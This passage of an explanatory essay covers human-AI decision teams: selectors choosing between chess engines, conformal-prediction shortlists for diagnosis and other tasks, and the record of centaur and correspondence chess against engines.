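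Each team played 1,000 games against an older version of Stockfish limited to the shallowest search. A win scored 1 point and a draw scored half a point.

| Who decides | Share of the points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert selector, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Expert selector, best result at any depth | 0.50 |
| Trained selector | 0.54 |
| Approximate perfect selector | 0.80 |
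| Expert playing its own moves | 0.94 |

Both realistic selectors beat the better adviser. Choosing at random scored between the two advisers, which fits Althöfer's result with the coin. The expert's best result is about 70 Elo points above Maia alone, and the trained selector's is about 100 above. These gains are at most half of what Althöfer's table suggests, but the comparison is rough because he had more information and used quite different programs.

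The trained selector clearly did better than the shallowest expert. Its lead over the best expert, about 0.04, is of borderline statistical significance, at 1.9 standard errors on a simple calculation that ignores draws. It is still remarkable that a network with no chess training and no view of the moves could choose between them as well as one of the strongest engines.

The score of 0.80 is of limited use as a target because the approximate perfect selector knows how the opponent will reply. It can try out the rest of the game before committing to a choice, and it gets another try at every disagreement. Its score shows that the advisers' proposals often contained a route to a good result, but not that a selector could have identified that route from the board. Measured against this ceiling, the best expert achieved about a quarter of the possible gain and the trained selector a little over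 a third.

### Why the stronger player was not the better selector

Searching more deeply made the expert engine far stronger but hardly improved its choices between proposals. Going beyond the shallowest search raised the team's score by little more than 0.02. At the greatest depth, the engine would have scored 0.94 if it had played its own moves.

Shoresh and Loewenstein think the likely cause is the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in allowing for what others do not know. Suppose that Maia proposes sacrificing a knight, which wins if five exact moves follow, and Leela proposes a quiet exchange. The expert sees the win and picks the sacrifice. But on the next turn it can again choose only between their proposals, and if neither is the exact move needed, the team has lost a knight for nothing. The expert evaluated the sacrifice as if it would play the rest of the game itself.

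Strong human players face this problem in hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), a paper on building strong engines that play well with weaker partners, cites the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. When he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often passes over the best move for one that suits the partner better. A selector who did the same would need to know both chess and which moves the partner can follow up.

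This explanation applies only when the choice is one of a series. When a decision stands alone, a selector who can evaluate the options accurately is the best possible, as Shoresh and Loewenstein point out. A loan officer who knows what each offer is worth does not need to know which program drafted it. She needs to know the programs' tendencies when she cannot judge the offers on their merits, or when someone else has to carry out her choice. A doctor who picks the treatment that would work best if the patient took four drugs at exact times every day may be making the same mistake as the expert engine.

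The teams count as synergistic because they beat Maia and Leela, but the strongest expert, at 0.94, would have done far better alone. Althöfer was likewise several hundred points stronger than his machines in 1985. Restricting someone to a choice between two proposals makes sense only if that person could not produce better ones alone. By the 1990s Althöfer could not, and neither can most people who now work with a strong chess engine.

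### What the trained selector had learned

The trained network may have become another chess expert. To find out, Shoresh and Loewenstein examined its attention, the weights it gives to different squares when it processes a position. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, so it had learned something about the game. But it gave no extra weight to the squares involved in the moves that Maia or Leela would propose. They therefore found no sign that it was predicting the proposals and judging them, although attention is an imperfect guide to what a network uses.

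They then compared the positions in which the network chose each adviser. Chess players count a pawn as one point of material and a queen as nine. On average, the network chose Maia when the team was 5.5 points ahead and Leela when it was only 1 point ahead. It also tended to choose Maia somewhat later in the game and when the opponent had fewer moves available. All these differences were small compared with the variation between positions, and none would have made a reliable rule for choosing between the advisers.

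A second network, trained to imitate the first using only 15 such features, scored 0.47 as a selector, so the features do carry useful information in combination. A simple weighted sum of them failed because it chose the same adviser every time. A person could not copy the trained selector with a short checklist of familiar chess concepts.

She would also find it hard to learn as the network did. Whenever its two advisers disagreed, the network was trained on the results of both moves. Althöfer saw only how the game went after the move he picked, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The network also had the same two advisers and the same opponent throughout. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test it with others, so a change of program might mean starting again, much as it did for Althöfer at AEGON.

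### When one adviser is much stronger

In the team described so far, the two advisers were nearly equal in strength. Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three successively stronger versions of Leela and kept Maia the same. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about half the points.

With the first of the stronger Leelas, both selectors still beat the better adviser, but the expert did better than the trained selector. With the other two, neither selector improved on Leela alone. The finding that knowing the advisers can matter more than knowing the subject therefore comes from only one of the four pairings, the one in which the advisers were about equally good.

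The approximate perfect selector still scored well above Leela, even in the most unequal team. It rarely chose the weaker adviser, so that adviser seems to help through a few very important moves. Part of this may be an artefact, because this selector assumes that the stronger adviser will play the rest of the game. But the rarity of these moves would explain why the other selectors failed. The trained one had few examples of them to learn from, and any selector that chooses Maia too often gives up a good move from Leela each time. The loan officer whose better program is right in 24 of every 25 split cases faces the same difficulty.

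## How many options should the machine offer, and who should narrow them?

Althöfer usually chose between two proposals because he had two machines. A designer who can set the number faces a trade-off, because a shorter list gives the person fewer bad options to choose from but is more likely to leave out the best one.

If only one answer is right and the person must choose from the list, her accuracy is a product:

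accuracy = chance that the right answer is on the list × chance that she picks it when it is there

Suppose a doctor has to name one of 16 skin conditions and a program lists the most probable ones. With these invented figures, the best length is in the middle:

| Conditions on the list | Right one is on the list | Doctor then picks it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
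| 3 | 95% | 92% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 98% | 86% | 84.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 76% | 76% |

When the program gives the doctor a list of three options, the two together do better than either the program alone, which scores 80%, or the doctor alone, who scores 76%. The list determines when she relies on the program, so she doesn't have to judge that herself.

The best list length depends on who is choosing. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes. An expert verifier recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, so she should see all 16 conditions. A random guesser picks blindly, and with the figures above he would do best with a list of one.

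### Setting the length by conformal prediction

A list of fixed length treats easy and hard cases alike. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets the length vary, while the designer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer. It works as follows:

1. Take a program that gives every possible answer a probability, and set aside some cases with known answers that it did not train on.
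2. Give each of these held-out cases a score, equal to one minus the probability that the program gave to the right answer.
3. Choose the coverage, which is the share of lists that should contain the right answer. Sort the m scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (m + 1) × coverage, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, list every answer for which one minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

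Suppose there are nine held-out patients, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the hospital wants 80% coverage. Since 10 × 0.80 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, and the program lists every condition with a probability of at least 30%. If a new patient has eczema with probability 45%, psoriasis with 35% and ringworm with 15%, the doctor sees eczema and psoriasis. If another has ringworm with probability 90%, she sees only ringworm.

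The method works because the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine. Her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth lowest of the original scores. The coverage holds even if the program's probabilities are inaccurate, though the lists then tend to be longer.

However, the guarantee is an average, so coverage could be 95% for common conditions and far lower for rare ones. The guarantee can also fail altogether if new patients differ from the held-out ones. Nine cases are too few in practice, because a hospital's actual coverage would typically miss the target by about 12 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for 120 cases.

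### Making people stay on the list

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring people to choose from such lists, but tested the idea only in simulations. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested it with 2,751 online participants, who made 194,407 judgements about 1,200 distorted pictures. Each picture showed one of 16 kinds of thing, such as a bear, a boat or a clock. People choosing freely among all 16 were right 76.0% of the time, and the program alone 84.8%.

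The strict version required participants to pick from the list, while the lenient version also let them choose "Other" and name something else. The strict version was more accurate at every threshold that gave competitive results. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, counts the strict system among those that beat both the person and the program.

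People did worse when they were allowed to leave the list. Leaving is the only way to be right when the answer is missing, but people also left lists that contained the answer. In the lenient version, they found the answer when it was missing from the list less often than they chose wrongly when the list contained it. That comparison overstates the harm from leaving, because some of those errors were wrong picks from the list. The participants also had no information that the program lacked, whereas a doctor who has examined the patient may have better reasons to leave the list.

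A list can also harm particular people while raising average accuracy. In the table above, a list of three leaves out the right condition for 50 patients in every 1,000. If the doctor alone would have diagnosed 20 of them correctly, the list has harmed those 20, even though total correct diagnoses rise from 760 to 874. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) gives a method for keeping the average rate of such harm below a chosen limit. Applying the method to the picture experiment revealed a trade-off between avoiding harm and raising accuracy.

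Direct evidence also supports letting the length of the list vary. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal lists with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The conformal lists were shorter on average, and their length also indicated how uncertain the program was. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

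### Why near-duplicates waste a shortlist

A conformal list contains the answers that the program rates most probable, whether or not the person can tell them apart. The patient in the earlier example had a 45% chance of eczema, 35% of psoriasis and 15% of ringworm. Suppose the doctor always recognises ringworm but can only guess between eczema and psoriasis.

| List | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|
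| Eczema, psoriasis | 40% |
| Eczema | 45% |
| Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm | 55% |
| Eczema, ringworm | 60% |

The conformal list is the worst of the four. The best list skips the second most probable condition, because including it would only make her doubt the first. But with that list she will miss psoriasis in every patient like this one, which may be unacceptable if the disease is serious.

De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, prove that conformal lists are in general not the ones that make people most accurate. They also prove that finding the best lists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. In simulations, their simpler method, which builds the list step by step, did nearly as well as the best lists and better than conformal prediction. It requires data on which answers people confuse, which somebody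 has to collect first.

Near-duplicate options waste space even when the person judges every option perfectly. Suppose a bank's program offers a baker three loans whose values to her vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the values are unrelated, the best of the three is on average worth 0.85 more than a typical loan. If the values have a correlation of 0.9, the best is worth only 0.27 more. The program would have to offer 17 loans this similar to help her as much as two unrelated ones.

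Variety is therefore worth some loss of quality. If the bank has one loan on the list and room for another, an unrelated loan that is on average one standard deviation worse adds slightly more than a near-duplicate (0.20 against 0.18). A program that lists its highest-scoring loans tends to produce variants of one loan, because similar loans get similar scores. The bank could instead require the offers to differ in something that matters to the baker, such as when repayments start or who guarantees the debt.

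### Fighting a wildfire from a shortlist

In the wildfire study, Straitouri and colleagues tested narrowing the options in a series of decisions, where each choice affects the next. Their 1,600 online participants each played ten games on a grid of 100 forest tiles. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and fire may then spread from the others to their neighbours, more easily where the trees are dense. A burning tile that the player leaves alone burns out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy tiles left.

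A neural network, trained on 150,000 simulated games, estimates how well the game would go after each possible choice of tile. The system rescales these estimates so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and the player may choose any tile within a set margin of the best. With a margin of 0, the player nearly always has to take the network's choice, and with a margin of 1, the player can choose any tile. With a margin in between, the player has few options when one tile stands out and more when several look about equally good.

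The team tried about 40 margins, with 400 games for each. At the best margin, around 0.1, players choosing from the shortlist earned an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing freely and 2.31% higher than the network alone, so there was synergy, but it was small. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so these percentages are reductions in damage. If free players lost 50 tiles, the network alone would lose about 36 and the players with the shortlist about 35.

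Even the 2.31% is probably a little too high, because it is the best of about 40 results (the optimizer's curse). The difference from the network was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but an ordinary significance test doesn't correct for picking the best result. The fact that several margins beat the network is more reassuring. The players and the network were given the same grid, so the gain did not come from private knowledge. People seem to have chosen well among tiles that the network rated almost equally.

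Straitouri and colleagues point out that their system can never do worse than the person or the AI alone, since the range of margins includes settings equivalent to each. This holds only once the designer has found the best margin. Their search method tries margins spread over the whole range, drops the regions that do clearly worse and tests the rest more finely. One example run was limited to 30,000 games. A hospital could not easily run that many trials, and some patients would get the worse lists during the search.

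### When only one option is left

The shortest list has one option, which the person only confirms. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people. They used data from 274 participants, who each oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten scenarios. Each scenario was a 40-second video ending in an emergency, such as a low battery or an obstacle ahead. Participants then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. Everybody saw six actions, but for three of the four groups a simulated AI greyed some out and left only one, two or four selectable. In the first nine scenarios, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI always left it selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

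People who could select only one action were the fastest and most accurate, but the design ensured their accuracy, since they could fail only by not clicking in time. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the work less meaningful than the groups with two or six actions did. On a seven-point scale, the gap in felt autonomy between the one-action and six-action groups grew from about 0.45 points after the first scenario to about 0.95 after the fifth, and stayed near that level.

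Accuracy did not differ significantly between lists of two, four and six actions. One likely reason is that the AI greyed out mainly actions that few people would have taken anyway, and left the wrong actions that people had picked most often in an earlier study. As with eczema and psoriasis, shortening a list helps little if it still includes the wrong option that people are most likely to choose.

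Among participants who had a real choice, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point of autonomy they reported feeling. Faas and colleagues take this as a reason to design for autonomy. But participants rated their autonomy after learning whether the drone had crashed, so success may have made them feel autonomous rather than the reverse.

### Who should narrow?

So far the machine has narrowed the options and the person has chosen among them, but the roles can be reversed. In hand-and-brain chess, the brain names a piece and the hand chooses how to move it. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* paired engines in these roles, with a weak Maia, rated 1100, as the hand and a version of Leela far stronger than any human as the brain. Maia alone still scored 40% against this pair, so Leela's help was worth only about 70 Elo points.

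The help was small because a good category can contain bad moves. Suppose the best knight move gives a 70% chance of winning, but the hand finds it only 30% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move that gives 40%. Naming the knight then gives a 49% chance of winning. If every rook move gives 55%, the brain should name the rook. One of the paper's engines calculates this way, and it did better as a brain than Leela. The best brain searched ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. Its team scored 60% against Leela's team, although the same engine scored less than 1% against Leela in ordinary chess.

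In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players, rated from 400 to 2200, each play one game with a Maia rated 1500 as their partner. On every turn, the player chose to be either the brain, which names the piece, or the hand, which makes the move. Players chose the hand on 609 moves and the brain on 558. In interviews, they said they let Maia narrow the options when they faced too many possibilities or had little time. They narrowed the options themselves when they feared that Maia would blunder, and many felt that naming the piece gave them more control than making the move.

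The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4 against programs rated close to the human player. This is better than an even score, but the teams always had the slight advantage of playing White, and nobody tested the players or Maia alone against the same opponents. The experiment therefore can't establish augmentation or synergy. On turns when players had just switched roles, moves damaged the position about 29% more than on other turns. Switching may have distracted the players, or they may have switched when they were already struggling.

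Whoever narrows the options can also influence the choice by ordering them. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) models a person who picks from an algorithm's shortlist, using either a ranking she made beforehand or one biased by the algorithm's order. If she fully adopts that order, she always picks the top item, and the team does exactly as well as the algorithm alone. Asking her to write down her own view before she sees the list would preserve what her judgement can add.

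The person and the machine may also have different preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) separates cases in which they still agree on the best item from cases in which they do not. If a bank's program ranks loans by profit, it may never show the baker the loan that suits her best, however accurate it is. She would do better to rule out some loans first, such as any that need a relative's guarantee, and let the program search the rest.

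## What did people add to computers in chess, and do they still?

The person in a centaur, unlike the coordinator in 3-Hirn, may play any move. In the 2000s centaurs seemed to play better than either people or engines alone, and chess became a standard argument for keeping people involved in automated work. In 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, borrowed the idea for what he called "centaur warfighting".

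### From León to freestyle

Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he promoted advanced chess, in which both players consult an engine during the game. He played the first match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and used the engine Fritz 5, and the six games ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, and he later said the result changed because the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to confirm that. The match also couldn't show whether either player with Fritz was better than Fritz alone, because both used the engine and neither played against it.

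In freestyle chess, entrants could use any computers, books or human helpers, or let an engine play alone. (The name now also refers to chess with a shuffled back row, as in ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026).) Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* held eight freestyle tournaments, known as PAL/CSS, on the online server of the software company ChessBase.

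The favourites in the first Freestyle tournament were two machines running Hydra, a system with purpose-built chess hardware that the PAL Group was developing. One had 16 processors and played without human involvement, while the other had 32 and a person sometimes intervened. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that they scored 3.5 and 4 points out of 8 respectively, and neither reached the quarter-finals. The Hydra team had installed the larger machine's software only two days before the start and had not fully tested it.

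An unknown entrant called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main tournament with 6.5 out of 8. Spectators suspected that a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was behind the entry. In the final, ZackS won 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated 1398. They used three ordinary computers and had no titled players on their team.

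The hosts had already drawn a different lesson in ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), which concluded that titled players with computers were in general much stronger than even vastly superior hardware on its own. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. But titled players and prominent computer teams had gone straight into the main tournament and made up about three-quarters of its 43 entrants, so that result is hardly surprising.

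The one unaided machine among the eight, Dieb Fritz, lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was using a weaker computer. At move 17 of one of their games, the machine put its central pawns on dark squares, where they later hemmed in its own bishop. Kosyrev won the endgame more than 20 moves later. ChessBase took the win as a sign of human long-term planning, but Kosyrev had offered a draw at move 18, so he probably did not foresee it.

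### How two amateurs won

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They first listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their experience of similar positions or on what most of the engines suggested. They split these up and each explored different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared evaluations from two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server.

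They did much of the work before the game. For the third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. They picked a move order they thought would lead Dobrov into the line they knew best, and it did. Each move added time to the player's clock, and by move 16 they had gained two minutes, while Dobrov was spending two or three minutes on every move. At move 23, nearly all their engines ranked a small pawn move first. They played a queen move instead, because it forced Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

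The two men therefore helped generate, evaluate and select moves. They also decided which lines the computers should analyse, a task that doesn't fit neatly into any of those three categories.

Kasparov drew a general lesson from their win, writing that a weak player with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong machine alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The final on its own is poor evidence for this, since a four-game match can easily go either way. The 12.5 points out of 15 in the earlier stages are better evidence that the team was good. But "weak player" is a misleading description of somebody with 10,000 engine games behind him. Cramton and Stephen were weak at ordinary chess but probably among the most practised people in the world at the game they had entered. Their win also doesn't show how much they owed to the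 way they made decisions and how much to preparation.

### The other seven tournaments

The second tournament, in 2006, fits Kasparov's lesson less well. The winner entered as Zor_champ, the name under which the smaller Hydra machine had played alone the year before. Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* describes it as a team running Hydra, so it is unclear what the people contributed. Vasik Rajlich, an international master, came second playing with Rybka, the engine he had written, and Rybka came third playing unassisted. The organisers then planned to lengthen the games from 45 minutes a side to 60, so that people could play "a more constructive role" against the pure engines.

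In the third tournament, Zorchamp and three unassisted copies of Rybka all failed to reach the final (Nickel, *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*), and Rajlich won. In the main stage of the sixth, a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first of 112 entrants (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). A month later, Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the same machine had finished only sixth in the ten-player final. Rajlich won again, this time with his wife Iweta, also an international master.

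Nickel's explanation, in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), is that centaurs did better in finals, where everyone plays everyone and teams can prepare for known opponents, than in open stages, where they learn whom they will play shortly before the game. He adds that chess masters did not do especially well in those years because many of them knew too little about computers. Rajlich's wins are hard to count as evidence either way, because he knew Rybka better than anybody and may have had a newer version than his rivals.

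### Did the teams play better moves?

Tournament results depend on luck, hardware and pairings, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves instead. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances in the PAL/CSS events with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. He evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013. Many freestyle teams had used Rybka, so an earlier comparison that evaluated moves with a later version of Rybka might have favoured them.

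The first measure was how often a player chose the move Stockfish ranked first. Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The second was average error, meaning how much worse Stockfish rated the moves played than its own choices. Freestyle teams took just under half of the top places on this measure.

The measures can give different results because some positions are easier than others. If an opponent captures a queen and only one move recaptures, any competent player will choose the same move as Stockfish. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) found more of these forcing positions in freestyle games. By their model, a player rated 3050 would choose the engine's first move 65.0% of the time in positions from three freestyle finals, but only 59.5% of the time in positions from games between engines. So part of the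 teams' lead in agreement reflects the kind of game they steered towards. People seem to prefer to resolve the position early, even when the engines advising them would have kept more options open.

The model can allow for this and estimate a rating from the moves alone:

| Games | Estimated rating | First 60 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
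| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The freestyle finalists led the engines of their day by about 120 points. Ignoring everything after move 60 reduces the lead to 56 points, though this removes about 30 moves from the average engine game and only six from the average freestyle game. The smaller lead is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not luck. It may be partly due to hardware, since the engines seem to have had one processor core each and a good freestyle team had at least four. These ratings also rely on Rybka's evaluations, so they may have the bias that Regan used Stockfish to avoid.

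Regan and colleagues concluded that by 2013 engines playing alone had practically caught up with the human-computer teams of five years earlier. In a first look at the freestyle tournament then in progress, they found that people still made the games more forcing but perhaps no longer raised the quality of play above that of the latest programs.

### Which people helped?

Kasparov's lesson also implies that skill at working with engines matters more than skill at chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch tested this in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023). They followed the same 112 people through ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments, using games from 2000 to 2017. In engine tournaments, people only choose and tune a program, which then plays alone.

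In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win a given game. In centaur games, where people play with the help of engines, a higher human rating made no detectable difference to the chance of winning and slightly reduced the chance of losing. The engine's rating made no detectable difference either, presumably because everybody could get a good engine. The person's record in earlier centaur games did predict results. A one-standard-deviation increase in this "human-centaur capability" raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. The capability was unrelated to the person's ordinary chess rating.

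This fits the New Hampshire amateurs well, but a record of past results reflects anything about a team that lasts from one tournament to the next, so a faster computer or a better file of prepared openings would count as human skill. Krakowski and colleagues checked a measure that doesn't rely on results, the number of different engines a person had used, and found that people who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. This suggests that knowledge of engines helped, though keen players who try many programs may also buy better hardware.

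The study also compares centaurs only with other centaurs, so it can show which people make better partners for an engine, but not whether the engine would have done as well alone.

### The lead shrinks

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 matched centaurs against engines. Thirty entrants played one another over 29 rounds, with 90 minutes a side plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they could choose to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. About five in six entries were centaurs. By Nickel's count after 18 rounds, centaurs had won 24 of their 96 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13, which put them ahead by 53.5 points to 42.5.

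That score corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. It slightly overstates the centaurs' advantage, because they played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. Of their 24 wins, 20 came with White. If we give both colours equal weight, their score falls from 55.7% to 54.4%, a lead of about 30 points. Luck could also have played a part. If centaurs and engines were equally likely to win each decisive game, the centaurs would still win 24 or more of the 37 about one time in twenty.

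The results by colour suggest that the advantage came from the opening, where White has more influence. Nickel thought that the centaurs gained mainly by exploiting opening advantages and had almost no edge when they failed to get one. Their results also depended on which engine they faced. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine on very powerful hardware, and in 30 games against centaurs it won 4, lost 4 and drew 22. The centaurs scored 58% against all the other engines.

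According to Nickel, a person could still decide how long to think, compare programs that disagreed, choose between moves that the engines rated equally, and aim for positions that a particular opposing engine was known to misplay. They could also direct the analysis, and one game shows how much this could matter. The centaur player Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but he trusted his engines, which rated it as a draw, and traded into an equal endgame. In tests afterwards, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the win from the original position, but about half a minute if somebody first played the check and the obvious replies on the board.

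Human involvement also had disadvantages. An engine playing alone uses its opponent's thinking time to prepare a reply and loses no time operating a computer. Centaurs had to enter their moves by hand, and some entered the wrong one. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists games decided by such accidents. In one, a slip of the mouse put a queen on the square next to the piece it was meant to capture, which lost a game that should have been drawn. Engines also had accidents, caused by software bugs. When Molina allowed for all these accidents, the gap between the top two players and the third nearly closed.

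In July 2014 the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tried to beat Stockfish 5, rated about 3290, in a four-game match with the help of a 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3050. Naroditsky (2014), in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, reports that he lost the first three games and drew the last, scoring 0.5 points out of 4. On those ratings, Rybka alone could have expected 0.8. The result gives no sign that he improved Rybka's play, though four games are far too few to prove that he made it worse.

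His notes describe how hard it was to know when to follow Rybka's advice. In the first game he "blindly followed" its top suggestion, which lost a pawn and then the game. He then lost faith in the program and rejected a later suggestion that was correct. In the second he defended a blocked position for more than 50 moves, grew tired, and quickly played a losing move that Rybka had only briefly preferred. In the third he rejected a sound exchange of knights because he disliked opening a line towards his king. His knowledge that engines misjudged blocked positions earned him a draw in the fourth game, his best result. He ignored Rybka's objections and chose an opening he knew well, which led to a completely blocked position. Stockfish evaluated this as winning for itself, but moved its pieces back and forth for some 50 moves until the rules made the game a draw.

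In 2017 the engine Zor, playing alone, won the Ultimate Challenge, a large freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes. The best centaur came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, which Molina wrote under his playing name, Ozymandias, gives performance estimates for all the players after 20 rounds. Zor has three wins and 17 draws, and the leading centaur has two wins and 18 draws, a difference of 11 rating points. One extra win is very weak evidence that Zor was stronger, particularly as one of its opponents had repeated, move for move, a losing line that another player had already tried against it.

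Molina still believed that a centaur played better than an engine, but he called the gap "negligible" and thought that choosing to play as a centaur had become more a matter of style than strength (Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*). In the same discussion, Thomas Zipproth, who builds opening books by computer, wrote that most wins in the tournament came from errors in prepared openings or from games against weak entrants. With so many draws, he said, mouse slips and lost connections could matter more than the quality of the engines.

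Programs now also make some of the choices between evaluations that centaurs used to make. Stockfish regained the engine championship in 2020 after adding a neural network. A rule in the program selected the network to evaluate roughly balanced positions and an older hand-written formula for lopsided ones.

### Chess with days to think

The world championship finals of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) have produced fewer and fewer wins, even though correspondence chess should suit people if they need time to be useful. Players have days for each move, a tournament can last years, and ICCF allows engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth final, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. The winner of ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* had six wins and ten draws, and the winner of its *World Championship 29 Final* had three wins and 13 draws.

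Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. Neither win is strong evidence of better play. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one opponent apparently entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding that first game and all of the second opponent's games, only one of the remaining 120 or so games had a winner. Such results are not unusual. A player in the online discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* recalled a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

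Edwards believes that people still contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he says that his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives examples. In an older game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that his opponent could block completely. Edwards instead found a rook move that was not in the standard book on the opening. It led to a different endgame, which he won, and the engines had not searched far enough ahead to show why.

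That was before neural networks made engines much better at judging positions. Edwards now thinks the main remaining hope is to manoeuvre patiently behind pawns that neither side can easily move. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, planning to lure one of Osipov's pawns forward until he could bring his rooks across and attack. After 37 moves the pawn was still two squares short of where he wanted it. He believed he could force it one square further, but that would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Osipov could claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan instead, and the game was drawn.

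His account deserves some weight, because he knows better than anybody which ideas were his. But he is a champion judging his own contribution, and he had no ordinary win in the final to support his account. The only ordinary win in the tournament was Osipov's, against Thomas Schwetlick, in which a rook was given up to secure a strong position for a knight. Nobody can tell from the moves whether Osipov or his engines thought of that.

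Close finishes also occur in Chess 960, where shuffling the pieces at the start removes most opening preparation. Seven players began a correspondence final in this format in August 2022 and finished it on 9 June 2026. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), the organisers needed a tie-break beyond the number of wins and the other usual criteria, and it favoured the player with the lower rating.

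### Why draws hide a small contribution

All these draws could mean that people no longer add anything, or that what they add no longer changes the result. Chess is very probably a draw if both sides play well enough. Once an engine makes almost no losing mistakes, a team whose human partner finds slightly better moves against it still only draws.

The records of play cannot easily separate these explanations, because only decisive games show which side is stronger. Suppose that centaurs win 60% of the decisive games they play against engines. It takes about 100 decisive games to distinguish this reliably from an even split, so the total number of games required is 100 divided by the share that are decisive:

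| Draw rate taken from | Draws | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games in Krakowski and colleagues' study | 39% | about 160 |
| Centaur games in the same study | 54% | about 220 |
| Centaurs against engines, 2014 | 61% | about 260 |
| Ultimate Challenge, 2017 | 89% | about 910 |
| 32nd correspondence final, without the irregular games | 99.2% | about 12,000 |

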